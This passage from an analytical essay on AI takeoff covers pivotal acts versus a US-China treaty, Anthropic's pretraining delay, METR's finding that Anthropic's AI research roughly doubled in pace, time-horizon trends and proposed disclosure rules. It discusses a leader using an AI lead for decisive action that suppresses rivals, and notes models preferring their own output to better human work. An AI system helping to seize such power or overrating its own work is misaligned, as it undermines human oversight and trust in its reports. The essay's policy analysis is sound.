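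Some people think that planning to act alone is a desperate choice but that there is no workable alternative, and that waiting for the world's governments to cooperate is worse. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that if a careful leader merely refrains from building dangerous AI, someone less careful will build it soon afterwards, since chips and knowledge keep spreading. He argued that somebody would have to prevent that, but that nobody had been able to name an action strong enough to do it and weak enough for an AI to carry out safely.

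If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, a failed treaty is as fatal as a failed pivotal act. But the argument doesn't show that a pivotal act is more likely to work, and his own requirements for one make success look very unlikely. MIRI, the institute he co-founded, has since worked on an international solution. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research, and would verify compliance because the parties don't trust each other. People could keep using today's safe AI.

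In Critch's terms, this would be a pivotal process. Getting governments to agree to it would be hard, but no leader would have to win a race, trust an untested AI and suppress everyone else afterwards. It would also be much easier to negotiate before the speed-up than during it.

### Spending the lead on safety

A leader can also use its lead to slow down and make its own AI safer. This requires no power over anyone else, but it takes up months of the lead that decisive action would also need.

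On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a small step of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to alignment and other projects.

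*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. A reader of the post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway.

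The delay probably shortens Anthropic's lead, and gives the world extra time, by much less than six weeks. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training run starts later but can use better methods. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. If the new alignment staff stay in their jobs, their work may matter more than the postponement.

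Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones, and Amodei has suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a stricter measure that would limit AI capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's computing power.

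| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI does all AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent limit from January 2027 | About a year until the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

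These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they are not independent. In all of them, waiting periods achieve so little because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while the new one is held back. Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

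Researchers disagree about how much delay would be enough. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, but he called today's models a "gold mine" for such research. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, even with AI helping on safety research.

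No company's lead is long enough to give it a year. The leading American companies are two to four months apart, so one that stopped completely would fall behind within that time. If they all stopped together, they would have perhaps four to eight months before China caught up, or up to 12 on Amodei's figures. Twelve months is only the lower end of what Amodei wants and far less than Lifland wants, which is why Lifland thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. Amodei also supports seeking a deal, but rejects stopping AI development altogether because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

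Staying in front in order to be careful also has a drawback. Amodei acknowledges that leading gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's lead encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions, which he considers badly inadequate. He adds that a company in second place can set a good example too.

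A lead may last longer than these figures suggest if the followers rely on copying the leader. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that slowing down American companies would also slow down China, whose laboratories would have weaker models to distill and less to steal. If half of China's progress came from copying, a six-month American lead would last through a 12-month American stop. But the better American companies become at protecting their models and methods, the less a US slowdown will slow China.

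## How to tell whether the sharp speed-up has begun

In the sharp speed-up, software efficiency doubles at shorter and shorter intervals because AI is doing the research. If efficiency keeps doubling every six months, progress is steady, however impressive the newest model looks. AI has improved quickly for years, so one more year of fast progress would not show that the speed-up had begun.

Companies also keep adding people and chips, which makes it hard to identify the cause of a jump. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered several explanations for the strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic might have caught up with its competitors. It might have used an unusually large amount of computing power, which it couldn't keep increasing at that rate. AI might be learning general skills that help with every long task. Or AI might be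 making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Only the last would be the start of a feedback loop, and Todd doubted it was the right explanation.

### Anthropic's pace in 2026

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

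According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

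METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a formal threshold for a sharp speed-up in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met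 it.

Progress at twice the old pace still falls short of an explosion. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automated research are still too small to trigger one, but that newer systems are probably bringing them close to that threshold. The analysis they cite for this dates from July, before METR finished its work.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The pace of progress has doubled even though computing power is growing no faster than before, which counts against the strongest claims that a shortage of chips holds research back. The shortage could still start to matter later, and Davidson concludes that it "still could go either way."

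Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even without further acceleration. In the first section's invented example, that speed-up would be enough for a leader six months ahead.

The next year of data should be more informative than the last. If Anthropic's pace in late 2027 is still about twice the old one, AI will have given research a large but limited boost. If it is four or five times the old one and still rising, without faster growth in chips or staff, the feedback loop is probably strong. Cotra points out that AI's contribution must grow even to hold the pace at double, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. A constant pace would not mean AI had stopped getting better at research.

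### Why more code is not faster research

The most quoted sign of automation is the share of code that AI writes. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Because this share is already so close to 100 percent, it has little room to rise during a speed-up. It also doesn't measure how much code is written or whether anybody needed it.

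In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, estimated what this increase means for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic formula then gives

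U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8,

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding, and U is the increase in research output per person.

If researchers produce eight times as much code, research output per person rises roughly threefold, and surprisingly, this hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time to other tasks. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to make them about 23 times as fast at writing it, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and AI needs to make them only about four times as fast.

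But the new code may be worth less than the old. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines to finish a task. Correcting for this would bring Kwa's estimate down to about 2. People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as code that completely reworks a project's statistics for a single check. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

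The gain shrinks again at each step because research also needs chips, and AI progress also comes from larger training runs. Cotra made the same kind of calculation in reverse, starting from METR's finding that overall progress has doubled.

| Increase in | Kwa, starting from code in mid-2026 | Cotra, starting from overall progress in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 times | – |
| Research output per person | 2.8 times | 4–9 times, and perhaps 10 by now |
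| Pace of software progress | 1.8 times | 2–3 times |
| Overall pace of AI progress | 1.4 times | 2 times |

(The 1.4 is not Kwa's own figure. It follows if software accounts for half of AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate.)

The two calculations give estimates of how much AI helps each researcher that differ by a factor of about three. Part of the difference could be real, since Anthropic's models improved between the two dates and AI helps with more than code. Otherwise, either the amount of code understates AI's help or overall progress has not quite doubled. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which fits Cotra's figure, but people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

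The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. This measure is more relevant than one that covers only code. But Anthropic classifies its own work, and Tadepalli notes that there is no agreed measure and that each company reports different statistics.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The last stretch of automation would then take about six months, short enough to feel sudden. But METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" there.

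### What AI can do alone

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the task lengths METR measures, called *time horizons*, are now doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. If that pace of doubling continues, they would reach a full working month, about 170 hours, in nine or ten months.

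*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. That pace is fast but fairly steady, so public models give little sign of a break in the trend.

The trend is also more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. At the present pace, an error of that size would shift a forecast by about four months.

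Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and AI does much worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers considered none of the designs useful.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met its standard for employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

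These results are strong evidence that AI can't yet replace a good researcher. They are weaker evidence of how much faster a researcher can work with AI, because a flawed draft might still save several days. Epoch AI also studies AI models rather than training them, so its work differs from an AI laboratory's. But all research involves picking out what matters, and if AI stays bad at that, the pace of research will still be limited by how fast people can do it.

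### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case so far of a field where slow progress became fast. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, systems from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold. School contests are very different from research, and most mathematicians could carry on as before.

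In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. As OpenAI explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

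Young mathematicians had noticed a change before this proof. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70 percent said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months.

A jump like this doesn't require AI to improve itself. Suppose AI's ability doubles every four months, and most of the open problems people care about lie within an eightfold range of difficulty. AI will then go from solving almost none of them to solving almost all of them in a year, even if its rate of improvement stays the same. The case therefore supports Yudkowsky's point about thresholds better than it supports the idea of a feedback loop.

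Patel thinks AI research will follow the same path as mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he said that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

The weak point of this argument is that proofs are easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof without human judgment, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of the four measures of AI ability it examined, and those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

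AI research falls between mathematics and a field like history in how quickly results can be checked. An AI can find out within hours whether a change makes a small model train faster. Testing whether the change still helps in the largest models takes months and a great many chips, and learning whether a whole line of research was worthwhile may take longer still. I expect parts of AI research to change as suddenly as mathematics did, and the choice of what to work on to change more slowly.

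More than one company can make sudden progress at the same time, as also happened in mathematics. In the same month as OpenAI's proof, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. An unreleased Anthropic model had produced the original proof. If one company had been a year ahead of the other, it could have been the only one making such advances for a while.

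### Why outsiders would find out late

Companies use their best models internally before selling them. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. The acceleration becomes hard to deny only when unreleased models are included.

Public statements can also lag behind what a company believes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. Well-informed outsiders had expected much less. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

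METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after that date. By comparison, the leader's margin in the earlier worked example became decisive after about three and a half months.

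Even someone with perfect access to the newest models could not detect a modest speed-up immediately. Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, or 3.5 points in three months. If the pace doubled, the best score after three months would be only 3.5 points higher than expected, and an error of a few points in each score could hide the difference. If the pace rose fivefold, the score would be 14 points higher than expected, and anyone with access to the newest models would notice. A government that saw only released models might not notice for several more months.

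Economic statistics would show the speed-up even later. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers has so far raised US output by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effects of the stock market boom. At an ordinary growth rate of 2 percent a year, that is about two to four months of growth. Most of the spending on data centers goes to imports, and Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". The gradual phase has therefore changed the economy very little, even as the pace of progress at one leading laboratory roughly doubled.

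### What companies would have to disclose

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies could track. It recommends using several at once, because each can mislead by itself. The table lists the five most directly relevant to a speed-up, with some ways they could go wrong.

| Measure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
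| Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | Whether software is improving faster | Developers may train models for the test |
| How the company divides its chips among different kinds of research work | How much AI labor it uses, and how many chips are left for experiments | The same run can serve two purposes |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks still need people | People may spend the time they save on work of little value |
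| Spending on chips as a share of all research spending | Whether AI is replacing people | It also rises when the company trains bigger models |
| What AI may do without human approval | How much control people have handed over | AI may rarely use the permission |

The first measure would probably reduce uncertainty the most. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing everything else would remove only 24 percent. But the simulations leave out computing power for experiments, so the second measure is needed too. Chan and colleagues explain that a better estimate of r requires data on how companies divide their research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI systems that do research.

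The figures would have to cover unreleased models, and existing rules are little help. Chan and colleagues find that these rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally for research or don't specify what companies must report.

Companies have a good reason to keep this information private. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. The things METR listed as unable to describe include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders most need to know. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report.

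Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly with figures combined across the industry. Combined figures could show that AI research was speeding up, but not whether one company was getting further ahead of the others. A government would need separate figures for each company to see a chance for decisive action coming.

A government would also need to know how to respond to the reports it receives. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both report measures of automation and oversight, but neither has proposed levels at which these would trigger limits. Reports would also have to be frequent. In the worked example, if reports came once a year, the first could show no change and the second could show that the window for decisive action was about to close.
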